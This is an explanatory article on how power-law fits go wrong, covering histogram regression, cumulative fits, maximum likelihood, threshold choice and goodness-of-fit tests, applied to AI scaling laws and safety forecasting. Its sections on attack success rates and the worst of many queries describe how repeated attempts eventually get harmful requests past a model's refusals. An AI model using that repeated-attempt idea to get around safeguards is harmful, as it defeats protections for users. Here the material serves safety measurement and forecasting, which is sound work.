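# Statistical pitfalls in fitting power laws to AI safety and capability measurements

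## What a power law is and where AI measurement uses one

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. It can be written y = A·x^(−α), where the constant α is the exponent and A sets the overall level. Scientists have reported power laws in the populations of cities, the intensities of earthquakes and the sizes of power cuts. AI researchers fit them to the error of language models as the models grow, to the success of repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and to the risk from the worst of many user queries. An analyst can fit a line to small-scale measurements and extend it to forecast results at a scale nobody has tested. This sometimes works well, but researchers who used power laws earlier in other fields found that such fits easily go wrong. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) re-examined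 twenty-four data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and rejected that hypothesis for some of them.

### The exponent and the log-log plot

Multiply x by some factor, and a power law changes y by a fixed factor too, no matter where on the curve x started. With α = 0.5, every tenfold increase in x divides y by about 3.16 (the square root of ten). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

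log y = log A − α·log x,

which is the equation of a straight line. So a power law looks straight on a log-log plot, a graph on which equal distances along either axis stand for equal ratios (1, 10, 100 and so on), and the size of the slope is the exponent. Other curves have a slope that changes from place to place on such a plot. The slope at one point, again ignoring its sign, is the local exponent, and only a true power law keeps it constant.

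The usual contrast is with an exponential, y = B·e^(−λx), where y changes by a fixed factor each time x increases by a fixed *amount*. The table shows an example of each.

| x | Power law, 100·x^(−0.5) | Its local exponent | Exponential, 100·e^(−0.01x) | Its local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 90.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 36.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.5 | 0.0045 | 10 |

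On log-log axes the exponential starts nearly flat and then falls ever more steeply, because its local exponent, λx, grows without limit. On semi-log axes (linear in x, logarithmic in y) the exponential is a straight line of slope −λ, and the power law is a curve that drops fast and then flattens. The signs reverse for quantities that rise with x, so a rising exponential is straight on semi-log axes and bends upward on log-log axes.

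### Distributions and curves

People use "power law" for two different statistical objects. Both make straight lines on log-log axes, so it is easy to misapply methods meant for one to the other.

A power-law *distribution* describes how often values of each size occur. Clauset and colleagues write its probability density as

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min)·(x/x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min.

Because x^(−α) diverges as x approaches zero, a distribution can follow a power law only above some lower cut-off x_min. In practice, usually only the tail follows one anyway. The exponent α must exceed 1 for the probabilities to add up to one, and it typically lies between 2 and 3. The share of values at least as large as x is (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)), so a log-log plot of this cumulative share has slope −(α − 1), while a log-log plot of the density has slope −α. Confusing the two slopes gives an exponent that is wrong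 by exactly one.

Power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the tail falls more slowly than an exponential, and extreme values are too common to ignore. Clauset and colleagues point out that the average American city had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but that this average is of little use because a large part of the population lives in cities that are orders of magnitude bigger.

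A power-law *curve* describes how one measured quantity changes with another, not how often values occur. For example, an experimenter might train eight models of different sizes and plot each model's error against its size. In AI work, the exponent of such a curve is often well below 1.

Power-law distributions and power-law curves require different statistics because their data differ. The data for a distribution are a single column of numbers, and chance determines which values appear. The standard way to fit a distribution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. An older method, which goes back to Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century, is to make a histogram, take logarithms and fit a least-squares line. This produces systematic errors, partly because the heights in a histogram are counts, and the counts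 far out in the tail are tiny. The data for a curve are two columns: x, which the experimenter usually chose, and y, which came from a noisy measurement. Regression is a reasonable tool for a curve, and the concerns are instead whether the formula is right and whether the range is wide enough. A straight-looking log-log plot does not prove a power law in either case.

### Loss against size, data and compute

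The best-known curves in AI plot loss. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Both measures describe the model at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

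Training a large model is expensive, so researchers train small ones and extrapolate. A fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data or compute goes by the name of scaling law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on the subject and found that 45 of them quantified the trend with a power law. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A much-used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

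L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data, so it is only the part of the loss above E that shrinks as a sum of power laws.

Loss has recently become a safety matter as well as an engineering one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Two weeks later, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published that company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Under the scheme they are discussing, a company would commit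 not to cross a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If it extrapolated loss badly, it would misjudge when its models would reach that limit.

### Success against attempts

Language models give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so the chance of at least one success goes up with the number of tries. Suppose a single attempt at problem i succeeds with probability p_i and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, which leaves

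1 − (1 − p_i)^k

as the probability of at least one success. With p_i = 0.01 this comes to 1% for one attempt and about 63% for a hundred. The average over all the problems in a test set is pass@k. Safety researchers apply the same arithmetic to harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. There p_i is the per-prompt success rate, and the average share of requests on which at least one of k attempts gets through is the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k.

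Neither pass@k nor ASR@k can itself be a power law for long, since both rise toward a ceiling of 1. The reported law is for the negative logarithm of the average:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, bring together two earlier findings of this form, one on mathematical problems and one on attacks against models that handle text, images and audio. With the made-up values a = 2 and b = 0.5, the formula gives an ASR@k of about 14% at one attempt, 82% at a hundred and 98% at ten thousand. When ASR@k is close to 1, −log(ASR@k) is nearly equal to the average failure rate, 1 − ASR@k, so the share of requests on which all k attempts fail shrinks approximately as a power of k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) states the law in that form, with 1 − pass@k falling as k^(−α) for large k.

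### The worst query among many

The third kind of curve concerns rare failures. A developer might test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but the released model may process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that drew a safe answer in testing can still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

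The more queries there are, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the threshold that a fraction 1/n of queries reach or exceed, and they use it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The power law again applies to the negative logarithm of the quantity people care about. As n grows, −log Q(n) falls toward zero as a power of n, and Q(n) approaches 1.

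This case has features of both a distribution and a curve. The points are plotted against n, but they all come from ranking the queries of one evaluation set, not from measuring the model again at each n. The plot is therefore the tail of a distribution with its axes rearranged, and the fit depends on the queries in that tail, which may be few. ASR@k has a milder version of the same problem, because researchers usually compute the whole curve from one batch of attempts, so neighbouring points share most of their random error.

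### Trends over calendar time

Researchers usually fit exponentials, not power laws, to plots of AI progress against the date. The most familiar example is the time horizon tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fitted a straight line on semi-log axes to 12 frontier models, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.96. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for models since 2023. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity against release date and fitted two straight segments, each equivalent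 to an exponential in perplexity. The first falls by 0.022 a year and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year.

One reason to prefer exponentials for trends over time is that a log-log plot needs a meaningful zero on the horizontal axis. Calendar time, unlike compute or number of attempts, doesn't have one, so a power law in time would change shape depending on which year the analyst chose as zero.

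A power law in compute becomes an exponential in time if compute grows at a constant rate. Suppose loss above the floor follows A·C^(−α) in compute C, and compute grows from C₀ by a factor g every year. After t years the loss above the floor is A·C₀^(−α)·g^(−αt). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) use this conversion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* to compare rich and poor developers over time. The connection also means a steady trend in time can depend on steady growth in spending. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where the time horizon is a power law in its inputs, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of 131 days would become 262.

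### What an error in the exponent does to a forecast

Small differences in an exponent can greatly change the compute needed to reduce a model's error. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute under the Hoffmann formula. Halving the error multiplies compute by 2^(1/α), where α is the exponent, so a factor of 90 corresponds to α ≈ 0.154. The factor would be 32 if the exponent were 0.20 and 1,024 if it were 0.10.

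Extrapolation is sensitive to the exponent in the same way. Let x₀ be the largest measured scale, y₀ the value at that scale, and F the extrapolation ratio, which is the target scale divided by x₀. If the fit is exactly right at x₀, the forecast at the target is y₀·F^(−α). An error of δ in the exponent makes the forecast too high or too low by a factor of F^δ, depending on the sign of the error.

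| Error δ in the exponent | F = 10 | F = 1,000 | F = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 4.0 | 15.8 |

When a power law is extrapolated over a factor of 1,000, an error of 0.1 in the exponent doubles or halves the predicted quantity. For attempts and queries, that quantity is the negative logarithm of a probability. The error makes little difference when attack success is near the ceiling, since a forecast that attacks will still fail on 2% of requests becomes 4% or 1%. It matters much more for rare failures, because doubling −log Q squares the probability and halving it takes the square root. A forecast of one in a thousand for the worst query could really be one in a million, or one in 32. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment means F = 1,000,000, and the same error then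 raises the probability to its fourth power or takes its fourth root.

Even this rule somewhat understates the error, because an error in the slope rotates the fitted line around the middle of the data, not around the largest measurement. If the measurements are spread evenly (on a log scale) over a factor of 1,000, the middle lies a factor of about 32 below the top, so an extrapolation of 1,000 behaves more like one of 32,000. A slope error of 0.1 then puts the prediction off by a factor of 2.8. The rule also assumes that the power law holds out to the target. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far that is safe to assume for scaling laws.

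## Estimating the exponent of a heavy-tailed distribution

Fitting a straight line to a log-log histogram often gets the exponent of a power-law distribution wrong by far more than 0.1, the error that was enough to double a forecast in the example above. In *On fitting power laws to ecological data*, James and Plank (2007) found that 15 of 24 papers that fitted power laws used a flawed procedure. Maximum likelihood is more accurate and takes less work because it needs no histogram. Both methods require the analyst to choose a lower cut-off x_min, which is the harder problem.

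### Fitting a line to a histogram

Take these ten values:

10.3, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 25, 35, 74.

The ten values are the rounded 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentiles of a power law with x_min = 10 and an exponent of 2.5, so a good method should return an estimate close to 2.5. In the traditional method, the analyst sorts the values into bins of equal width and counts the values in each bin. The analyst then takes the logarithm of each count and of each bin's midpoint, and fits a least-squares line. The absolute value of the slope is the estimate.

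| Bin | Count | Count expected from the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 20–30 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 30–40 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 40–50 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 50–60 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60–70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 70–80 | 1 | 0.10 |

The line has a slope of −1.09, so the estimate is 1.09 instead of 2.5. Most of the error comes from the last four bins, which cover 40 to 80. The power law predicts 0.8 values in that range, and the sample has one, which is about right. But zero has no logarithm, so the three empty bins drop out of the regression. The remaining bin has a count of 1 where the expected count was 0.10, so its point is ten times too high, at the far end of the line. Every bin that stays in the regression contains at least one value, so the points far out in the tail, where expected counts are below one, are always too high, and the fitted line is too shallow. Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and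 goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, call the bias from dropping empty bins important.

More data does not solve this, because a bigger sample fills more bins but the histogram still ends in a long stretch of bins with one value or none. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, generated a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and the fitted line gave 2.26 ± 0.02, which is 12 standard errors below the true value.

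Taking logarithms also makes the noise very uneven, whereas least squares assumes that every point has the same random error. Bauke (2007), in *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods*, points out that if we expect a share p of N values at some size, the logarithm of the observed share has a standard deviation of about √((1 − p)/(Np)). For small p, this is about one over the square root of the expected count. Suppose we draw 10,000 whole numbers, starting at 1, from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. About 7,450 will be 1s, with an error in the logarithm of 0.006. About 24 will be 10s, with an error of 0.21, which is 35 times as large, yet the regression weights both points equally. The noise is also lopsided, since a count that is 50% too low lowers the logarithm by 0.69, while one that is 50% too high raises it by only 0.41.

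Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, still found a significant bias after weighting each bin by its count. They attributed this to the many tail bins with a count of exactly zero or one.

A more common remedy is logarithmic binning, where each bin is wider than the last by a fixed factor, so that the tail bins catch more values. The analyst must divide each count by the width of its bin, or the slope will be −(α − 1) instead of −α. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen used bins that doubled in width and got an average estimate of 1.78 for data with a true exponent of 2.5. Bauke could not reproduce such a large error and got 2.40 in a similar experiment. He suspected that the difference came from the details of the binning, which is a reason to distrust the method, since the analyst chooses those details.

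The last fault, which is unrelated to noise, is that ordinary regression fits the slope and height of the line separately. A power-law distribution with a known x_min has only one free parameter, because the probabilities must add up to one and so the exponent also fixes the height. James and Plank give an example from a study of grey seals, with 96 movements of between 2 and 15 km. The fitted line was ln p = −1.26 ln x − 0.474. The probabilities for a power law with that slope and height add up to one only if it starts at 31 km, about twice the longest movement in the data. Another analysis of the same data, with logarithmic bins, gave an exponent of 0.8, which is impossible for a power-law distribution. Maximum likelihood gave 2.05, although an exponential distribution fit the data much better than any power law.

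### Fitting a line to the cumulative curve

The cumulative curve uses no bins. The analyst sorts the n values from largest to smallest and plots j/n against the j-th largest value on log-log axes. The estimated exponent is one plus the absolute value of the slope. There are no empty bins to drop, and each point summarises many values, so the curve is much smoother than a histogram.

For the ten values above, the cumulative fit gives an exponent of 2.19, which is much better than 1.09, but its reported standard error is far too small. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.99 and a standard error of 0.04 from the usual regression formula. But by the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased method can estimate this exponent from ten values with a standard error below 0.47.

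The error bar is too small because the points are not independent. Four of the ten values are at least 20 and three are at least 25, and both counts include those three. If chance had put one more large value in the sample, all the points to its left would have moved up together. The plot would still have looked like a smooth line, but with a different slope. The regression formula estimates the noise from how far the points scatter around the line, and points that share their errors scatter very little.

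Clauset and colleagues found the same thing with 10,000 values. Regression on the cumulative curve gave a good estimate, 2.4869 ± 0.0003 for a true exponent of 2.5, but the error was about 44 times the reported standard error. The smallest justifiable standard error would have been 0.015. Bauke showed the real uncertainty by repeating a cumulative fit on 500 samples of 10,000 whole numbers. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.016 for maximum likelihood on the same samples. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures use a regression through the ten riskiest queries, where the points share their errors in the same way.

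Some economists and statisticians still defend a modified form of regression on ranks. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) sets the height of the line so that the probabilities add up to one, then corrects the remaining bias. It also cites a proposal by Gabaix and Ibragimov to subtract ½ from each rank before taking logarithms. Such modifications can work well. Virkar and Clauset mention that one robust version of least squares, by Aban and Meerschaert, is identical to the maximum-likelihood estimator. The objection to least squares therefore applies to the ordinary regression line and its error bar, but not to every version of the method.

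### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Maximum likelihood starts from the probability density of a single value, ((α − 1)/x_min)·(x_i/x_min)^(−α). If the values are independent, the density of the whole data set is the product of n such terms. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

L(α) = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

The best α is the one that makes L as large as possible. At that point the derivative is zero,

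n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i/x_min) = 0,

and solving for α gives

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

The hat marks an estimate. The standard error depends on how sharply L peaks, because if many values of α explain the data almost equally well, the data cannot tell us much about which is right. The second derivative of L is −n/(α − 1)². In large samples the variance of the estimate approaches one over the size of this number, so the standard error is about

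(α̂ − 1)/√n.

This equals the Cramér–Rao limit, so in large samples no unbiased estimator is more precise. Clauset and colleagues trace the estimator to a 1957 paper by Muniruzzaman, but most statisticians call it the Hill estimator, after a 1975 paper by Hill. Texts on extreme values usually report ξ = 1/(α − 1) instead, which is the average of ln(x_i/x_min).

For the ten values, with x_min = 10, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope:

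| x_i | 10.3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x_i/10) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The logarithms add up to 6.37, so α̂ = 1 + 10/6.37 = 2.57, with a standard error of 1.57/√10 = 0.50. The estimate is close to 2.5, but with only ten values it is imprecise. Doubling the largest value from 74 to 148 would lower the estimate only to 2.42.

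For samples this small, both formulas need a correction. Corral and Deluca show that α̂ − 1 is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, which is 11% for ten values. Correcting this bias lowers the estimate to 2.41. Their exact formula for the standard deviation of α̂ gives 0.62 here instead of 0.50. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb, which reduces the bias to about 1%. The random error is still substantial. If the true exponent is 2.5, the standard error is 0.21 with 50 values and 0.1 with 225.

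### Whole numbers need a different formula

Many heavy-tailed quantities are counts, such as the number of links to a web page or the number of times a word appears in a book. The formula above assumes that x can take any value above x_min, so its estimate can be badly wrong when x takes only whole-number values.

The problem is easiest to see when x_min = 1. With an exponent of 2.5, about three-quarters of the values are exactly 1, and ln 1 = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. In a continuous power law with the same exponent, the values between 1 and 2 all add a little. The sum is therefore too small for whole-number data, which makes the estimate too large. In a test by Clauset and colleagues, the continuous formula gave 4.46 when the true exponent was 2.5.

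For whole numbers, the probability of x is x^(−α)/ζ(α, x_min), where the zeta function ζ(α, x_min) is the sum of k^(−α) over all whole numbers k from x_min upward. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that maximises

−n ln ζ(α, x_min) − α Σ ln x_i.

The maximum-likelihood exponent for discrete data has no closed formula, but a computer finds it easily. A good approximation is the continuous formula with x_min − ½ in place of x_min. Clauset and colleagues found this accurate to about 1% once x_min reaches about 6, whereas the uncorrected continuous formula is that accurate only once x_min reaches about 100. People who rely on software can apply the uncorrected formula by accident, because the Python package *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) treats data as continuous unless the user specifies otherwise.

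### Tests on synthetic data

Real data can't show which method is best, because the true exponent is unknown. Clauset and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 whole numbers and 10,000 continuous values from power laws with an exponent of 2.5 and x_min = 1, and applied each method to both samples. The table shows each method's estimates and standard errors.

| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
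|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through histogram, logarithmic bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through cumulative curve, equal bins | 2.37 ± 0.02 | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through cumulative curve, no bins | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 4.46 ± 0.03 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |
| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.19 ± 0.01 |

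Fitting a line to the histogram gave exponents that were off by at least 1, while regression on the cumulative curve was off by at most 0.13. Maximum likelihood was the most accurate method when its formula matched the type of data, but less accurate than the cumulative fits when it did not. Almost all of the bad estimates had standard errors too small to cast doubt on them. For example, one estimate was 1.39 ± 0.05 when the true exponent was 2.5.

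These results come from one data set of each type, but others have run the experiment on many samples. In an earlier test, Goldstein and colleagues drew 50 samples of 10,000 whole numbers, again with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to the full histogram gave an average exponent of 1.59, while maximum likelihood gave an average of 2.500 with a standard deviation of 0.017. Bauke got almost the same averages from 500 samples, 1.60 and 2.500.

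Goldstein and colleagues also fitted a line to only the first five points of the histogram, at the values 1 to 5. The estimates averaged 2.500, so the bias was gone. This supports the explanation that the bias comes from the tail, since about 96% of the numbers in such a sample are 5 or less and the counts at these five points are all large. But the standard deviation was 0.045, so this method needs about seven times as much data as maximum likelihood to match its precision. It is also of little use with real data, where the first few points usually lie below x_min.

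### Choosing the lower cut-off

In all of these tests the researchers knew x_min. With real data they have to choose it, and the choice can matter more than the method of estimation. For a data set on American power cuts, Alstott and colleagues got an exponent of 2.27 with x_min = 230 and 1.22 with x_min = 1. James and Plank tried a range of cut-offs on the areas of 789 farms in New Zealand, and their estimates ran from 2 to 3.3.

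If the cut-off x_min is too low, the fit includes values that do not follow the power law, which biases the exponent. If it is too high, the analyst discards good data and the random error grows. Setting it too low is usually worse. Clauset and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets that followed a power law only above 100. The average estimate moved away from the true exponent quickly as they lowered the cut-off below 100, but only slowly as they raised it.

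Maximum likelihood can't choose the cut-off. Each increase in x_min leaves fewer values to explain, so the likelihood favours the highest cut-off available. Many researchers have instead looked at a log-log plot and picked the point where it seems to become straight, which is subjective. Clauset and colleagues recommend a method based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

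D = max |S(x) − P(x)|, over all x ≥ x_min.

Here S(x) is the share of the remaining data that is at least as large as x, and P(x) is the share that the fitted power law predicts. The analyst takes each value in the data in turn as a possible x_min, discards everything below it, estimates α by maximum likelihood, and calculates D, then chooses the x_min with the smallest D. S(x) and P(x) differ when x_min is too low because the smallest remaining values don't follow the power law, and when it is too high because the remaining sample is small and noisy.

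To test this, they made data that followed an exponential below x_min and a power law above it, with a continuous slope where the two met. The method worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the true x_min. A table that Goldstein and colleagues made for a different purpose shows why it needed so many. Even when the data truly follow a power law, D exceeds 0.058 in a tenth of samples of 100 values and 0.019 in a tenth of samples of 1,000. The test distribution differed only slightly from a power law just below x_min, and in a small sample, noise hides a gap of one or two percentage points. A sharper break would presumably be easier to find with less data, but a safety evaluation with a few hundred queries has far fewer than 1,000 values in its tail.

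Later work found problems with the method even in large samples. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, applied it to data that followed a power law over the whole range, so the best choice was to keep all of it. The method discarded more than a quarter of the data in about a quarter of cases, and more than half in 8.4% of cases. The typical error in the exponent was 37% larger than with all the data. The usual 95% confidence interval missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time, because the standard error formula (α̂ − 1)/√n treats x_min as known in advance.

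Corral and Deluca object that the method can also fail in the opposite direction. They report simulated data with a true power-law tail for which it set x_min far too low, and the power law then failed a goodness-of-fit test it should have passed. They instead propose taking the lowest cut-off above which the data still pass such a test. No method is generally accepted. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 and say that analysts often ignore the uncertainty this choice introduces.

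The bootstrap is a fairly simple way to include that uncertainty. As Gillespie (2014) describes it in *Fitting heavy tailed distributions*, one draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, re-estimates both x_min and α, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain both estimates are. For the frequencies of the 18,855 different words in *Moby Dick*, x_min was 7 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and α was 1.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Estimates from smaller data sets are much less stable. When Clauset and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the number of followers of 103 religions, the tail contained 39 religions, give or take 26.

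If the aim is to extrapolate, it may be better to fit a more flexible tail. Belzile and Davison used 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua to estimate the daily rainfall expected only once a century. With the Hill estimator, the estimate rose steadily as they lowered the cut-off and included more days. But it hardly changed with the generalised Pareto distribution, which has an extra scale parameter and includes tails that are not power laws.

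All of these procedures return an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law. As Corral and Deluca note, the maximum-likelihood formula depends on the data only through their geometric mean, so for a given x_min, any two samples with the same geometric mean get the same exponent, even if one came from an exponential distribution.

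## Testing a power law against its rivals

The standard error of a fitted exponent can be tiny even when the data don't follow a power law. Suppose 10,000 values above 15 come from an exponential distribution with λ = 0.125. Fitting a power law by maximum likelihood gives an exponent of about 3.6, with a standard error of 0.03. But the local exponent of this distribution is 0.125x, which rises from 1.9 at x = 15 to 12.5 at x = 100, so 3.6 is only a kind of average over the range containing most of the values. The standard error measures how precisely the data determine the best power law, assuming that some power law is correct. R² doesn't test that assumption either. Clauset and colleagues note that R² is rarely low in practice, because a straight line can account for most of the variation even when the true curve bends.

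A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data lie further from the fitted power law than chance would explain. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the power law and a particular rival fit the data.

### The goodness-of-fit test

Even data from a true power law never match it exactly, so the analyst has to know how large a mismatch chance alone produces. Clauset and colleagues find this out by simulation:

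1. Fit a power law to the data, and record D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fit.
2. Create an artificial data set of the same size. If 20% of the real values lie above x_min, each artificial value has a 20% chance of coming from the fitted power law and an 80% chance of being a random pick from the real values below x_min.
3. Fit a new power law to the artificial data, with its own x_min and exponent, and record D for that fit.
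4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real data.

A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of the artificial data sets fitted the power law at least as badly as the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. To estimate p to within ε, they advise generating at least 1/(4ε²) artificial data sets, which is 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.01.

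The refitting in step 3 is essential. Fitting the power law to the real data makes D smaller than it would be for a law fixed in advance. Without refitting, the values of D for the artificial data sets would be too large, and the power law would seem to fit the real data better than it does. The standard formula for the distribution of D assumes a law fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply here.

Researchers usually hope for a low p-value because it counts against a null hypothesis they want to reject. Here the power law is the null hypothesis, so a high p-value means the test found little evidence against it. A threshold of 0.1 rejects power laws more readily than the common 0.05, and it wrongly rejects about a tenth of true ones.

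### What a high p-value does not show

A p-value above 0.1 means only that the test found no clear misfit, possibly because the sample was small. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from three distributions, all starting at 15: a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a log-normal distribution with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2 (the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm), and the exponential from the example above. With 100 values, all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot and had an average p-value above 0.1. The average p-value for the log-normal and the exponential fell toward zero only as the samples grew. The test uses only the values above x_min, so it can still be weak for a large data set if x_min is high.

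A power law may pass a goodness-of-fit test and still fit worse than another distribution. For the intensities of 12,773 solar flares, the power law's p-value was 1.00, the highest possible. Yet a power law with an exponential cut-off, which falls faster at large values, fitted the same data significantly better.

A low p-value is strong evidence of a departure from a power law, but it doesn't show that the departure is large. With enough data, the test detects departures too small to matter for most purposes. Altmann (2024) points out in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that very large databases invariably make deviations from such laws statistically significant.

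### The rival distributions and the likelihood-ratio test

The table lists the usual rivals to a power law, where ∝ means "proportional to". The last column gives the local exponent of the density, which shows how each rival's curve bends on a log-log plot.

| Distribution | Density for x ≥ x_min | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | ∝ x^(−α) | α |
| Exponential | ∝ e^(−λx) | λx |
| Log-normal | ∝ (1/x)·exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) | 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ² |
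| Stretched exponential (Weibull) | ∝ x^(β−1)·exp(−λx^β) | 1 − β + λβx^β |
| Power law with exponential cut-off | ∝ x^(−α)·e^(−λx) | α + λx |

To compare the power law with a rival, the analyst fits both to the same values above x_min by maximum likelihood and adds up the differences in log density:

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)],

where p₁ is the fitted power law and p₂ the fitted rival. If R is positive, the data are more probable under the power law. If it is negative, they are more probable under the rival.

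R also depends on chance, so its sign alone can mislead. Clauset and colleagues use Vuong's method, which divides R by σ_R·√n, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the n individual differences. If the two distributions fit equally well on average, the result behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution and lies outside ±1.64 only 10% of the time. A low p-value therefore means that one distribution is clearly better, while a high one means that the data don't show which is better.

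For the ten values used earlier to illustrate maximum likelihood, the best-fitting exponential above 10 has λ = 0.076. R is 0.94, so the data are about 2.6 times as probable under the power law as under the exponential. But the ten log-likelihood differences range from −0.60 to 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Dividing 0.94 by 0.43·√10 gives 0.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. So ten values are too few to distinguish this power law from an exponential, which is usually the easiest rival to exclude.

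The power law with a cut-off needs a modified test because it becomes a pure power law when λ = 0, so it can never fit worse. The modified test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than an extra parameter would produce by chance.

In simulations with log-normal and power-law data, Clauset and colleagues found that relying on the sign of R alone produced many wrong answers at moderate sample sizes. When they counted only results with a p-value below 0.05, the error rate fell to a few per thousand, because they left the doubtful cases undecided. The comparison slightly favours the power law, since the analyst chooses x_min to suit the power law and then fits the rival to the same tail.

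### Twenty-four data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied both tests to their 24 data sets. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed were the sizes of web requests, earthquakes and forest fires, the numbers of links and visits to web sites, the wealth of the richest Americans, and the number of reaction partners of chemicals in a bacterium. The table gives some examples, with a negative score in the fourth column meaning that the log-normal fitted better.

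| Data set | Values above x_min | Goodness-of-fit p | Score against log-normal (p) | p for adding a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 0.49 | +0.40 (0.69) | 0.18 |
| Populations of US cities | 580 | 0.76 | −0.09 (0.93) | 0.62 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 547 | 0.68 | −0.28 (0.78) | 0.70 |
| Telephone calls received | 102,592 | 0.63 | −2.03 (0.04) | <0.01 |
| Solar flares | 1,711 | 1.00 | −0.80 (0.42) | <0.01 |
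| Sizes of web requests | 6,794 | <0.01 | +1.77 (0.08) | 1.00 |
| Earthquakes in California | 11,697 | <0.01 | −7.14 (<0.01) | <0.01 |

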